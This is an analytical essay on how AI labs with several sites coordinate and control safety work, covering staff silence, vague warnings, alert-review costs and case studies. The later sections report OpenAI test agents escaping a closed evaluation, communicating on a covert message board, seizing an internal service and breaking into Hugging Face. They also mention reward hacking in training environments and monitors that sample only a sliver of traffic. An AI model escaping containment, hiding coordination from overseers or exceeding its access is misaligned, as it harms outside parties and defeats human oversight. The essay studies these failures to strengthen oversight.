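Managers may have a different impression. According to *China Speaks Out*, a study of Chinese employees with German bosses, German managers frequently receive little or no input from their Chinese staff, though a few manage to encourage it. Both results could be true. Knoll and colleagues suggest that people in different cultures may define the situation differently. An employee who never thought it her place to comment may not remember staying silent on that occasion. If a lab asks its staff whether they have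 held back concerns, the office where people hold back most could therefore give the most reassuring answers.

### The dispute over national culture scores

All such comparisons depend on whether a single number can describe a country's culture. In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney challenged the assumptions behind Hofstede's scores in *Hofstede’s Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences*, and questioned whether national cultures systematically cause behaviour. A course page from Tallinn University summarises two of his points, that IBM is not typical of any nation and that its employees do not represent their compatriots.

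Hofstede (2002) replied that McSweeney had focused on the IBM data and ignored the checks against other data. The first check came from a business school in Lausanne, where Hofstede taught while on leave from IBM. Similar results from outside the company weaken the objection that IBM is unusual, but they don't make the scores a guide to individuals. Hofstede himself thought that some people took his ideas too far, and wrote, "At times my supporters worry me more than my critics."

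McSweeney (2013) cites a recalculation of Hofstede's data in which nationality explained only about 2% to 4% of the differences in individuals' values. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%. For individualism, the aspect of national culture that researchers have studied most, a review of the research put the share at 1.2%. The mistake of inferring a person's traits from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* lists further criticisms of Hofstede and GLOBE, including that they neglect variation within countries and use survey questions that probably reflect the outlook of Western male managers.

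In the silence survey, scores for resignation varied much more within countries than between them. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.72 points, and country explained about 6% of the variance. The standard deviation was therefore about √0.06 × 1.72 = 0.42 points between countries and about √0.94 × 1.72 = 1.67 points within them. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the average gap between two random values is 1.13 times the standard deviation. Two employees from the same country would then differ by about 1.9 points on average, and the averages of two countries by about half a point. A manager who knows that a colleague is Japanese or British can therefore predict very little about whether that colleague will speak up.

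Differences between averages can still matter to a lab that depends on hundreds of warnings. If two sites each have 200 safety concerns a year, and staff report 80% of them at one site and 75% at the other, the second site will report ten fewer. No manager could detect this from one person's behaviour, but the lab might notice it by comparing how often its sites report similar problems. National scores can help a lab decide where to look, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular engineer in Singapore or London is hiding something.

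### What "likely" means to a reader

Even when an employee speaks up, readers may not understand her words as she intends. The best evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what the term meant, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

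In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger study of people in 24 countries who read IPCC statements in 17 languages. Readers generally took the probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing a numerical range beside each term considerably improved understanding and made interpretations more alike across countries, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's guidelines.

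Readers misread probability words in much the same way in every language studied, so labs can't treat this as a problem only for foreign offices. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance, so even two native English speakers in San Francisco may disagree about it. Translation may add to the confusion. In a separate comparison, Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's intended meanings than British readers' were.

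These studies tested the general public on climate reports, not engineers on messages from colleagues. People who work together every day may learn what each of them means by "likely". Staff at different sites have fewer chances to learn this, and may not realise that they understand the word differently, because its meaning seems clear to each of them.

An evaluator in London might report that a safeguard will "very likely" fail under a certain attack, meaning a 95% probability. A release manager in San Francisco who reads this as 62% may decide to launch and watch for trouble. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC give each term a default range, which authors could narrow when they had better evidence. In his example, "likely" would mean 60% to 85% by default, and an author could write "likely (65%–75%)". A lab could adopt the same rule for model reports. The evaluator should also say how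 many tests she ran, because a range based on three attempts deserves less trust than the same range based on 300.

A number helps less with "concerning", because the word doesn't express a probability. The writer may mean that the result surprised her, that the harm would be serious, that she wants a second opinion or that the release should stop. The reader needs to know what could happen, how likely it is and which decision it affects. Severity levels, which grade findings by how fast staff should act, can make the urgency clear.

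"Low risk" is probably the most dangerous of the three terms, because it tends to lead readers to do nothing. It can mean a small chance of harm, a modest harm that happens often, a model that is safer than the previous one, or a model that is safe only while a particular filter is working. Even an accurate probability may mislead readers who don't know how much people will use the model. For example, if customers run two million tasks a day, a fault that occurs in one task out of 10,000 will occur about 200 times a day.

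### A vague message and no reply

In a hypothetical case, a junior researcher in Tokyo finds that a model gives dangerous instructions in Japanese that it refuses to give in English. She sends the log to a senior team in San Francisco with the comment "we may want to look at this", and two weeks later the team has done nothing.

In the survey, Japanese employees chose "No Opinion" about as often as Americans, which gives a manager little reason to conclude that she was too deferential because she is Japanese. Her behaviour also has several possible explanations that don't involve national differences.

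Rank can also affect how people give and receive warnings. Junior staff everywhere have reasons to soften what they tell senior people, who may influence their careers and usually know more. Senior people may also give less weight to a junior colleague's warning. People in authority can overrule even a clear warning from someone from their own country, as American managers did with American engineers before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

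Language is another factor. The researcher may have learned "we may want to" as a polite way to make a firm request, without knowing how weak it sounds to an American reader. The word "we" also makes it unclear who should look. A native speaker could easily write the same sentence, but would be more likely to notice that it sounds optional.

The team may instead have understood her and had forty other messages to deal with. Or one of its members may have started an investigation without telling her, so that from Tokyo the team only appears to have done nothing. Even then, the missing acknowledgement can do harm, because the researcher may conclude that warnings have no effect and keep the next one to herself. Knoll and colleagues measured this kind of silence, which comes from resignation. The lab could then mistake her silence for a trait of Japanese culture when its own failure to reply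 caused it.

Each explanation predicts something that the lab could check:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rank | She writes more bluntly to her peers, and junior staff in San Francisco soften their warnings to senior teams just as much |
| Second language | She considers the message urgent but native speakers read it as a mild suggestion, and her version in Japanese is stronger |
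| Workload | Clear warnings from colleagues in San Francisco waited just as long during the same two weeks |
| No acknowledgement | The team's records show that somebody opened the log or began work on it |
| National norms | Junior staff soften warnings to their seniors more in Tokyo than in San Francisco, even when they do the same job and write in their first language |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Comparing junior and senior staff within each office is important because comparing only Tokyo with San Francisco would mix the effects of nationality and rank if most senior staff work in San Francisco.

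A lab could also run an experiment with old findings, writing a vague and an explicit version of each and varying the rank and office of the supposed sender. Senior staff would each receive a random selection and say how soon they would act on each finding. If explicit wording brought faster action but the sender's office made no difference, the lab should work on wording. To study the writers, the lab could give junior staff in every office the same log and ask them to report it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Knoll and colleagues studied voice between the sites of an AI lab, so how much nationality matters there is still an open question.

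The researcher can write a better message without waiting for the answer. She could say that the model gave the instructions in 14 of 20 attempts in Japanese, that she thinks the release version is 80% to 90% likely to do the same, and that she needs to know by Thursday who will check. If everyone had to give these details on a standard form, junior staff would find it easier to be blunt, and people writing in a second language would not have to judge how strong a phrase sounds. If the senior team has time for only ten of its forty messages, though, a clearer warning may move ahead of others, but thirty will still have to wait.

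## Coordination costs and control costs

Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend fitting together work that depends on several of them. Control cost is the time and effort a company spends making sure every site follows the same goals, rules and standards. *Tactical Approaches for Alleviating Distance in Global Software Development* (Carmel and Agarwal, 2001) defines coordination as integrating each task with each organisational unit so that the unit contributes to the overall objective, and control as keeping to goals, policies, standards or quality levels. A company can exercise control formally, through budgets and written guidelines, or informally, through peer pressure.

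In the case of the short monitor log, the London engineer incurs a coordination cost when she asks San Francisco what the gap means and waits for an answer. San Francisco incurs a control cost when it checks that London and Tokyo are both running the repaired version. Carmel and Agarwal note that coordination and control have largely blended in knowledge work, and a single phone call could do both. The distinction is still useful because a change that reduces one cost may increase the other, and managers can easily miss the increase.

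### When one cost falls and the other rises

Coordination takes the most effort when two sites work on the same thing at once. Carmel and Agarwal found that many companies avoid this by giving the distant site either simple, well-defined tasks or full ownership of a product. One American software firm opened a centre in India to do maintenance, and within a few years the centre owned whole minor releases, such as the move from version 2.1 to 2.2. The American developers could then spend nearly all their time on the next major version. Ownership makes distance less of a problem because the two sites need to contact each other less often.

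When sites communicate less, head office also has fewer chances to see how the other site works. Suppose engineers at the San Francisco head office and in London build a monitor together. They spend 40 hours a month on questions and calls between the sites, and five hours checking that both use the same test standard. The lab then makes London responsible for the whole monitor. Questions and calls fall to ten hours, but the San Francisco engineers no longer see the daily work and spend 20 hours a month on audits. The total falls from 45 hours to 30, although the time spent on control has quadrupled. If the lab skips the audits, it appears to save 35 hours, but people in San Francisco may not notice when London changes the threshold for an alarm.

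In the opposite arrangement, the San Francisco office approves every change to the monitor. This makes control simple because one person applies one standard. But each request from London has to wait until San Francisco opens, and each question about it adds at least a day.

### Exchanging less information or handling more

In the 1970s the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith explained why uncertain tasks need more coordination. People can plan a task and then work separately if they know in advance what it involves. Otherwise they have to exchange information as they work, and the more uncertain the task, the more they have to exchange. Galbraith described two ways an organisation can reduce its need to exchange information and two ways it can increase its capacity to do so.

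A lab can reduce the need for coordination by building in slack, meaning spare time or resources. For example, it could leave three days between the last evaluation and a release. If the London office couldn't answer a question until after the weekend, the San Francisco office would then not have to choose between guessing and postponing the launch. However, every release would come three days later, including those that raise no questions.

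The other way is to make a unit self-contained. London could run all the biological evaluations, with its own biologists, engineers and computers, and send San Francisco only the results. London would rarely need to ask for help, but the lab might have to employ the same kind of specialist twice.

An organisation can raise capacity by investing in systems that carry information up to decision-makers. One example is Anthropic's plan to keep central records of its critical development activities and analyse them with AI. Such a system can collect far more than staff could report by hand, so somebody has to decide which alerts a person should review.

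A lab can also build direct contacts between units, so that information doesn't have to go up one hierarchy and down another. Carmel found that 47% of global software teams had a cultural liaison, often a manager who travelled between sites and cleared up misunderstandings. Some Indian software firms placed about a quarter of a project's staff near the customer, usually the more experienced ones. A lab could move one of the monitor's builders from San Francisco to London, where the cost engineer could ask the builder about the log on the day she saw it. This would help only while the builder's knowledge stayed up to date, and it would leave the lab with one fewer builder in San Francisco.

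### Fifteen pairs or five links

The number of possible links between sites grows faster than the number of sites. With n sites there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six sites have 15. If San Francisco acts as a hub and the others communicate only through it, five links are enough. A seventh site would add six links if every pair communicated directly, but only one if it communicated through the hub.

A hub can also reduce reading. If each of the six sites sends its ten monthly findings to all the others, every site receives 50, for a total of 300 readings. With a hub in San Francisco, staff there read the 50 findings from elsewhere and might forward each of the month's 60 findings to the one site that needs it, for a total of 110 readings. This works only if the San Francisco staff know which site needs each finding.

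The delay the hub adds depends on the direction a finding travels. The table below uses the same assumptions as the earlier San Francisco and London example and applies to the northern summer. Staff in San Francisco forward each finding on the day they read it.

| Average wait in hours | Direct | Through San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| London to Tokyo, Monday to Thursday | 12 | 12 |
| London to Tokyo, Friday | 60 | 60 |
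| Tokyo to London, Monday to Thursday | 4 | 28 |
| Tokyo to London, Friday | 4 | 76 |

Sending a finding from London to Tokyo through the San Francisco hub adds no delay, because San Francisco's working day falls between theirs. From Tokyo to London, the finding arrives a day late, or three days late if sent on a Friday, because London closes just as San Francisco opens. A manager who tested the hub only with messages from London would miss this delay.

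A hub is also a single point of failure. If the person in San Francisco who sorts the findings is ill, overloaded or wrong about what matters, the other five sites can't warn each other. With direct links, all ten pairs of those sites could still share findings. Each extra hand-off is also another chance for a warning to get lost. If each hand-off loses one finding in 20, a direct message fails 5% of the time and one sent through the hub fails nearly 10%.

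Making London a second hub would bring the total to only nine links. The network would stay connected if either hub were lost, and Tokyo could reach London directly. These counts treat each site as a single correspondent, though. A lab could have five links between its cities and still have dozens of teams in San Francisco that never speak to each other.

### The price of reporting everything

Staff could report everything instead of judging what matters. Suppose a lab collects 20,000 records a month from its sites, and 20 of them describe something serious. An automatic monitor catches 95% of the serious records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 19 correct alerts (95% of 20) and about 200 false ones (1% of 19,980). Only about one alert in 12 is real, because harmless records far outnumber serious ones.

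If a specialist needs half an hour for each alert and costs the lab $150 an hour, the monthly review takes about 109 hours, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. It costs about $16,400, or $860 for each serious record found. The monitor still misses one serious record a month. The lab could lower the monitor's threshold to catch 99% of serious records, but suppose it then also flags 5% of harmless ones.

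| Each month | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious records caught | 19 | 19.8 |
| False alarms | 199.8 | 999 |
| Total alerts | about 219 | about 1,019 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Hours of review | 109 | 509 |
| Cost of review | $16,400 | $76,400 |

The lower threshold adds 800 alerts a month and catches 0.8 more serious records a month, or about ten a year, at a cost of $75,000 each. That may be cheap if one of the ten concerns a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, but expensive if they are all billing faults. Reporting only the average cost per serious record caught, which is under $4,000, would obscure the choice of whether to pay $75,000 for each extra one.

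The result is worse if the lab lowers the threshold but hires no more reviewers. If reviewers still have time for only 219 alerts and pick them at random, they would find about four serious records instead of 19. They could avoid most of this loss by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, since those would have crossed the original threshold. Extra reports therefore do the most harm when they arrive in a shared inbox in no particular order.

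Reviewers can also make mistakes because most alerts are false. At the original threshold, someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 91% of the time, and at the lower one 98%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes mistakes of this kind in the company's review of training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from by trial and error. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated monitors flagged, and problems began to arise faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

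Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use has a similar bottleneck. Its researchers read about 50 cases a week by hand, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page assessment of its models' dangers, published in August 2026. The example's 219 alerts a month happen to come to about the same number. A second automatic stage removes common false alarms first. As thezvi reads the figures, it reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones. A filter that reduced the example's false alarms by the same factor and discarded half of the serious records would leave about one false alarm and nine or ten serious records. Reviewing those would take only five or six hours, but the lab would miss the other half.

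Labs also save money by not monitoring everything. According to another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's monitors read all of the internal output with extended reasoning from common agent tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic that uses tools and about 0.02% of the rest. The commentary places the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in the 0.2% group. If a monitor reads one record in 500 at random, it will probably miss any given event, however well it judges the records it reads.

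*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Reviewing 30,000 incidents at half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, or about three months for 30 full-time reviewers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

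The total is less certain than it sounds, because it comes from unnamed sources, who said that it could grow. It is also less alarming, because some incidents come from red-teaming and most have caused no known harm outside the companies. The labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. If the sources are right, something of interest happened in nearly all of these cases, whereas most of the 219 alerts in the example are false. The reviewers' main task is then to work out which cases were dangerous.

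### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

In the late 1970s, the management scholar William Ouchi distinguished three ways to get people to act in an organisation's interest: markets, bureaucracies and clans. In a market, the organisation pays for results. Anthropic's bug bounty programme, for example, pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. This works where the company can recognise a good result. Paying employees for each safety finding would be riskier, because they could earn more by reporting trivial ones, which reviewers would then have to read.

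A bureaucracy sets rules and checks that people follow them. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It wrote a common specification, asked the environments' owners to test and fix them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. The control costs included the freeze itself and the hours staff spent on testing and reviews.

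A clan relies on shared values. The London cost engineer may report the short log because she and her colleagues would feel uneasy about ignoring it, although no rule mentions monitor logs and nobody will pay her for it. Ouchi thought clans were most useful where managers can neither measure the result nor specify the right procedure, which is true of much of the work of noticing unexpected dangers. But shared values take time to develop, so a new office whose staff have all joined within six months may need more written rules than the head office.

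Most labs presumably use all three. But in a lab with several sites, people at one site may rely on a control that has stopped working at another.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's August report describes a serious failure of control. The company uses blocking classifiers, which are programs that stop a conversation when a user appears to be seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon. The first models with this protection came out in May 2025, but Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them, had no such classifier until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

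The cause was a flag, intended only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. Dangerous requests therefore left no alerts to review, so a lack of alerts did not show that the traffic was safe. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes in the report that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

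When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

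That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on one model's review of millions of conversations. If Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous exchange, the staff never saw it. Finding few suspicious transcripts also does little to excuse the gap, because Anthropic could not have known during those eleven months that nobody was misusing the access.

The published accounts of the report do not attribute any of this failure to geography. The gap arose because a standard the company applied elsewhere did not cover one group of users. An internal exemption lowers coordination costs because staff can use a model without asking the safeguards team about each task. But it adds a control cost, since someone has to check who is using the exemption.

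The check itself could take little time. Suppose a lab has 50 routes by which people can reach its models. Once a month, an engineer sends through each route a harmless test message that the classifier should block, and confirms that the classifier blocks and logs it. At five minutes a route, this takes just over four hours. If traffic was steady, Anthropic's contractors produced about 12 million exchanges a month, so a monthly test could have found the gap after at most 12 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

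However, the engineer can test only the routes on her list. Anthropic wrote that its previous risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A test programme based on that report would probably have left those platforms out. Keeping the list complete is harder than running the tests, because it depends on every team that opens a new route telling whoever keeps the list.

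Anthropic has since raised its February rating of the relevant risk from very low to low. It also now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist, which is reasonable given that it missed such a large one. Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms through an outside tip, because its own controls had not detected it. A few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

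### The argument for a single site

If the coordination and control costs of dispersed work are so high, a lab might do better to put all its safety staff in one city. The argument for this has four premises, and each has a reply.

1. Safety work costs less to coordinate and control at one site. Staff can talk without an appointment, and managers can apply one set of rules. This is probably true of work that safety staff do with one another. But they also have to deal with product engineers, customer offices and contractors, and moving the safety team to San Francisco doesn't bring the Tokyo sales office with it. And, as the Microsoft studies suggest, two safety teams in the same building could still coordinate badly if they answer to different executives.

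2. One city can supply the people the lab needs. Carmel and Agarwal reply that a dispersed team may be the only way to bring together talented people from around the world. If Anthropic asked its 60 or so safety researchers in London to move to San Francisco and half refused, it would lose 30 people in order to make the other 30 easier to talk to. Choosing London as the single site would cause the same problem for those in San Francisco. The premise is stronger for a small, new lab that has not yet hired anyone abroad.

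3. One site can respond whenever a finding appears. An office that opens from nine to five on weekdays has staff at work for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. Offices in San Francisco, Tokyo and London together cover 120 hours, or 71%, in the northern summer. A single site can narrow the difference by paying people to be on call at night. The people awake in Tokyo may also be unable to help. When work passes between sites each day, each site has to leave it in a state that the next can continue without asking questions, and Carmel and Agarwal report that very few companies have done this successfully. Cover at all hours is therefore a good reason to have several sites only if each has someone who can assess an urgent finding.

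4. One site can check its own work. People who share an office, a manager and a set of assumptions can easily make the same mistake. A team elsewhere can repeat a test before it hears how the first team explained the result. The best evidence for outside checks comes from other organisations: as thezvi reads the August report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much better at finding new ways round Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other methods. But a second office isn't independent if it answers to the same manager and wants the same release to go ahead. A checker also needs access to evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a non-public document with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring and the company's own review of its report.

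The first premise is strongest for tasks that require people to talk several times a day, such as working out why a monitor's log is too short. The fourth is weakest for tasks where familiarity is a drawback, such as trying to fool that monitor. A lab could therefore keep the people who build and repair a monitor in San Francisco and have a London team attack it. The two teams would need few routine conversations, but they would still have to agree in advance on which version London tests, who reads the results and how soon they must reply.

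## When one team knows and the lab does not

An engineer in London may know that a monitor has stopped working while the manager in San Francisco who is about to approve a release does not. Someone could reasonably say that the lab knows about the fault, but for a safety decision it matters which people know and whether they know who else does.

Individual knowledge is what one person knows. The cost engineer with the short monitor log has it once she works out what the gap means. Mutual knowledge is what people know and know they share. If she tells the release manager about the fault and he replies, they have mutual knowledge of it. Transactive memory is knowing who knows what. The manager has it if he knows which colleague built the monitor, even if he doesn't know how it works.

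Game theorists define mutual and common knowledge a little differently. For them, a fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and common knowledge only if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People at work rarely need the endless version, but often need the first two or three layers. If the London and San Francisco sites each run half of an evaluation, and stopping only one half is useless, each site needs to know that the other has received the order to stop.

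### Knowing whom to ask

The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s, drawing on the way couples divide up what they remember. One partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of the car insurance. Neither has to remember everything, as long as each knows what to ask the other.

Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in 1995 by teaching people to assemble radios. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. The researchers attributed much of the difference to transactive memory, because people who had trained together had learned who was good at which part.

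A lab's new office is like the groups whose members trained apart. Its engineers may be as skilled as those at head office, but they haven't watched their distant colleagues work. Like the staff at Lucent, they may struggle to identify the right person at another site. A staff directory helps only partly, because job titles seldom show who fixed a given fault.

### Thirteen student teams

The best-known study of how mutual knowledge breaks down is Catherine Cramton's *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (2001). Cramton followed 13 teams of students, each with members at universities in different places, as they worked on a business project for several weeks, mainly by email and online chat. She analysed their messages and their own accounts of the work, and found five kinds of failure. The right-hand column adds invented examples from a lab.

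| What went wrong in the student teams | What it could look like in a lab |
|---|---|
| Members did not explain their local circumstances, or their partners forgot them | San Francisco does not know that London is closed for a public holiday |
| Information reached some members but not others | A warning goes to a mailing list that leaves out Tokyo |
| Writers and readers disagreed about which part of a message mattered | A reader answers the question about billing and overlooks the sentence about the monitor |
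| Some members got information sooner than others | Tokyo debates a test result that London has already corrected |
| Members misread silence | London takes the lack of a reply to mean that San Francisco has repaired the fault |

Silence caused trouble because it could mean so many things. A student who didn't reply might have agreed, disagreed, not cared, been away, had a computer problem or missed the question. Her partners had to guess, and they often blamed her character when the cause was a circumstance they couldn't see. Someone who seemed lazy might have been taking exams. After a team made this mistake, its members trusted each other less and found it harder to learn what had really happened.

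Suppose one in 20 messages between two sites is lost, and everyone who receives a warning acknowledges it. A warning arrives 95% of the time, but the sender gets an acknowledgement only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If she gets no acknowledgement, there is about an even chance that her warning never arrived, so she has good reason to send it again.

If only half of the recipients acknowledge a warning, the sender gets no reply about 55% of the time, and the warning has been lost in only one of every 11 such cases. She will soon learn that silence rarely means a lost warning, and stop asking. Warnings will go missing as often as before, but fewer people will notice. A lab therefore benefits from acknowledging routine messages, because a missing reply to an urgent one then stands out.

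Cramton's study is a limited guide to labs because the students had no common boss, had usually never met and could stop working together when the course ended. She also had no comparison group of teams working in one place, so the study can't show how much of the teams' trouble came from distance. Two teams in the same San Francisco building could misread each other's silence too. The five failures are most useful as a source of questions to ask about a real case.

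### Unnoticed, unshared and unheeded warnings

A warning sign can fail in three ways. It is unnoticed if nobody sees that it points to a possible danger. It is unshared if someone sees the danger but does not tell anyone who could act. It is unheeded if it reaches someone who could act and that person does nothing, or too little. A single incident can include all three, on different dates and in different teams.

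Warnings that are missed, not shared or ignored need different remedies. Better monitoring helps staff notice warnings, and clear reporting channels help them share what they notice. If warnings are shared but ignored, the lab may need better evidence, a different decision-maker or a lower threshold for stopping. Suppose staff notice 80% of dangerous faults, pass on half of those and act on half of the ones they pass on. They then act on 20% of all faults. Noticing every fault would raise that share only to 25%, while passing on every fault they noticed would raise it to 40%.

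Investigators can easily misclassify an incident. A single email can prove that someone noticed a fault, but to prove that nobody did, they would have to question everyone who might have seen it. "Nobody noticed" is therefore often the first explanation and the most likely to change. On August 10, 2026, for example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that AI agents were using a secret message board. Sixteen days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent using it in late May.

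### OpenAI: eight weeks from sighting to explanation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This section focuses on who at OpenAI knew what, and when. The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

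| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI has not said what the team did with this information |
| June 27 | Responders to a security alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
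| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, but the leaders of the response did not know of the message board or see its significance |
| July 7 | – | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
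| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | Staff began an investigation and started stopping the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face found matching evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

An independent researcher later found evidence that the agents had probed Hugging Face on May 13, before the first sighting, in ways that went beyond what OpenAI had described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Outsiders have also attributed other activity to OpenAI's agents, including activity on a dormant German wiki. The May 13 probing could have served as a warning, but no one has shown that anybody noticed it at the time.

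The late-May sighting was different because a team had already seen both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders of the July 5 response. That wording is compatible with the team telling nobody, telling its own manager, who took it no further, or filing a report that the leaders never opened. This was most likely an unshared warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell at which point it stopped being passed on.

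The clearest unheeded warning came on June 27, when responders investigated an alert and found the message board, but advised letting the run continue. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a message board meant that one of the barriers had already failed, whatever the agents were using it for. The advice had some merit because ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software, so aggressive behaviour is normal there, and stopping a run wastes expensive computing time. If the on-call staff didn't know that another team had seen disallowed internet access a month earlier, they would also have had less reason to worry than the lab as a whole did.

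Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, lacked information or thought they needed someone else's permission to stop the run.

The events between June 27 and July 5 are in some ways more troubling. Responders had found the message board, yet eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it. This was a failure of transactive memory within the part of the company whose job was to collect such information. The leaders didn't need every detail of the earlier alert, but they needed to know that colleagues had investigated it so that they could ask what those colleagues had found.

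The response team removed exposed passwords, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the agents' message board. But the team didn't know the agents had been communicating, so it had no reason to check whether they still could. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

### Three clues in three places

Groups often fail to combine information even when their members are in the same room. In a 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for a student office. In some groups, the researchers divided the best candidate's advantages among the members, so that each knew only some of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. These groups usually chose someone else, and their members spent much of their time discussing facts they all already knew.

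An invented example shows how much a lab could gain by combining clues. Suppose staff initially think there is a 5% chance that a test environment has a serious leak. Three teams then each observe something that is six times as likely if there is a leak as if there isn't. The odds of a leak start at 1 to 19, and each observation multiplies them by six.

| Observations known to the person deciding | Estimated chance of a leak |
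|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 24% |
| Two | 65% |
| Three | 92% |

If the lab stops an evaluation when the chance of a leak passes 50%, three teams with one observation each would all let it run, but a manager who knew of any two of the observations would stop it. Each team would have applied the rule correctly, so an investigator who interviewed them separately might find no mistake.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because the observations might have a common cause unrelated to a leak. The sightings at OpenAI on May 26, June 27 and July 5 also differed in how alarming they were. But all three involved agents doing things they were not supposed to, and two involved a message board. Someone who knew about all three would have had a much stronger case for keeping the evaluations closed on July 7.

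The link between the agents and the Hugging Face break-in was also a hidden profile, this time split between two companies. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who, and OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that the agents had broken in. On July 20, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face about evidence they had found in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised some of it from its own investigation.

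### Where the OpenAI teams sat

OpenAI has not published where the teams worked, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does not settle the question. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, studying around 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. They concentrated on July 7 to July 13, after the three missed opportunities, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the missed signals but doesn't give the teams' locations either.

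Time zones alone cannot explain the delay. In the earlier worked example, a finding sent from San Francisco to London took an average of 55 hours to arrive and have one question about it answered. OpenAI had about six weeks, or roughly 1,000 hours, between the late-May sighting and the restart on July 7, which was enough time for many such exchanges.

Distance could still have played a part. If the team that saw the agent in May worked in a different city from the incident responders, it may not have known whom to tell, though two teams on different floors could have had the same problem. On the published evidence, boundaries between teams best explain why the leaders lacked the information on July 5, and judgement best explains why the run continued on June 27. Some of OpenAI's planned changes are consistent with this reading. The company says misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the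 usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is specifying which teams must take part in the response.

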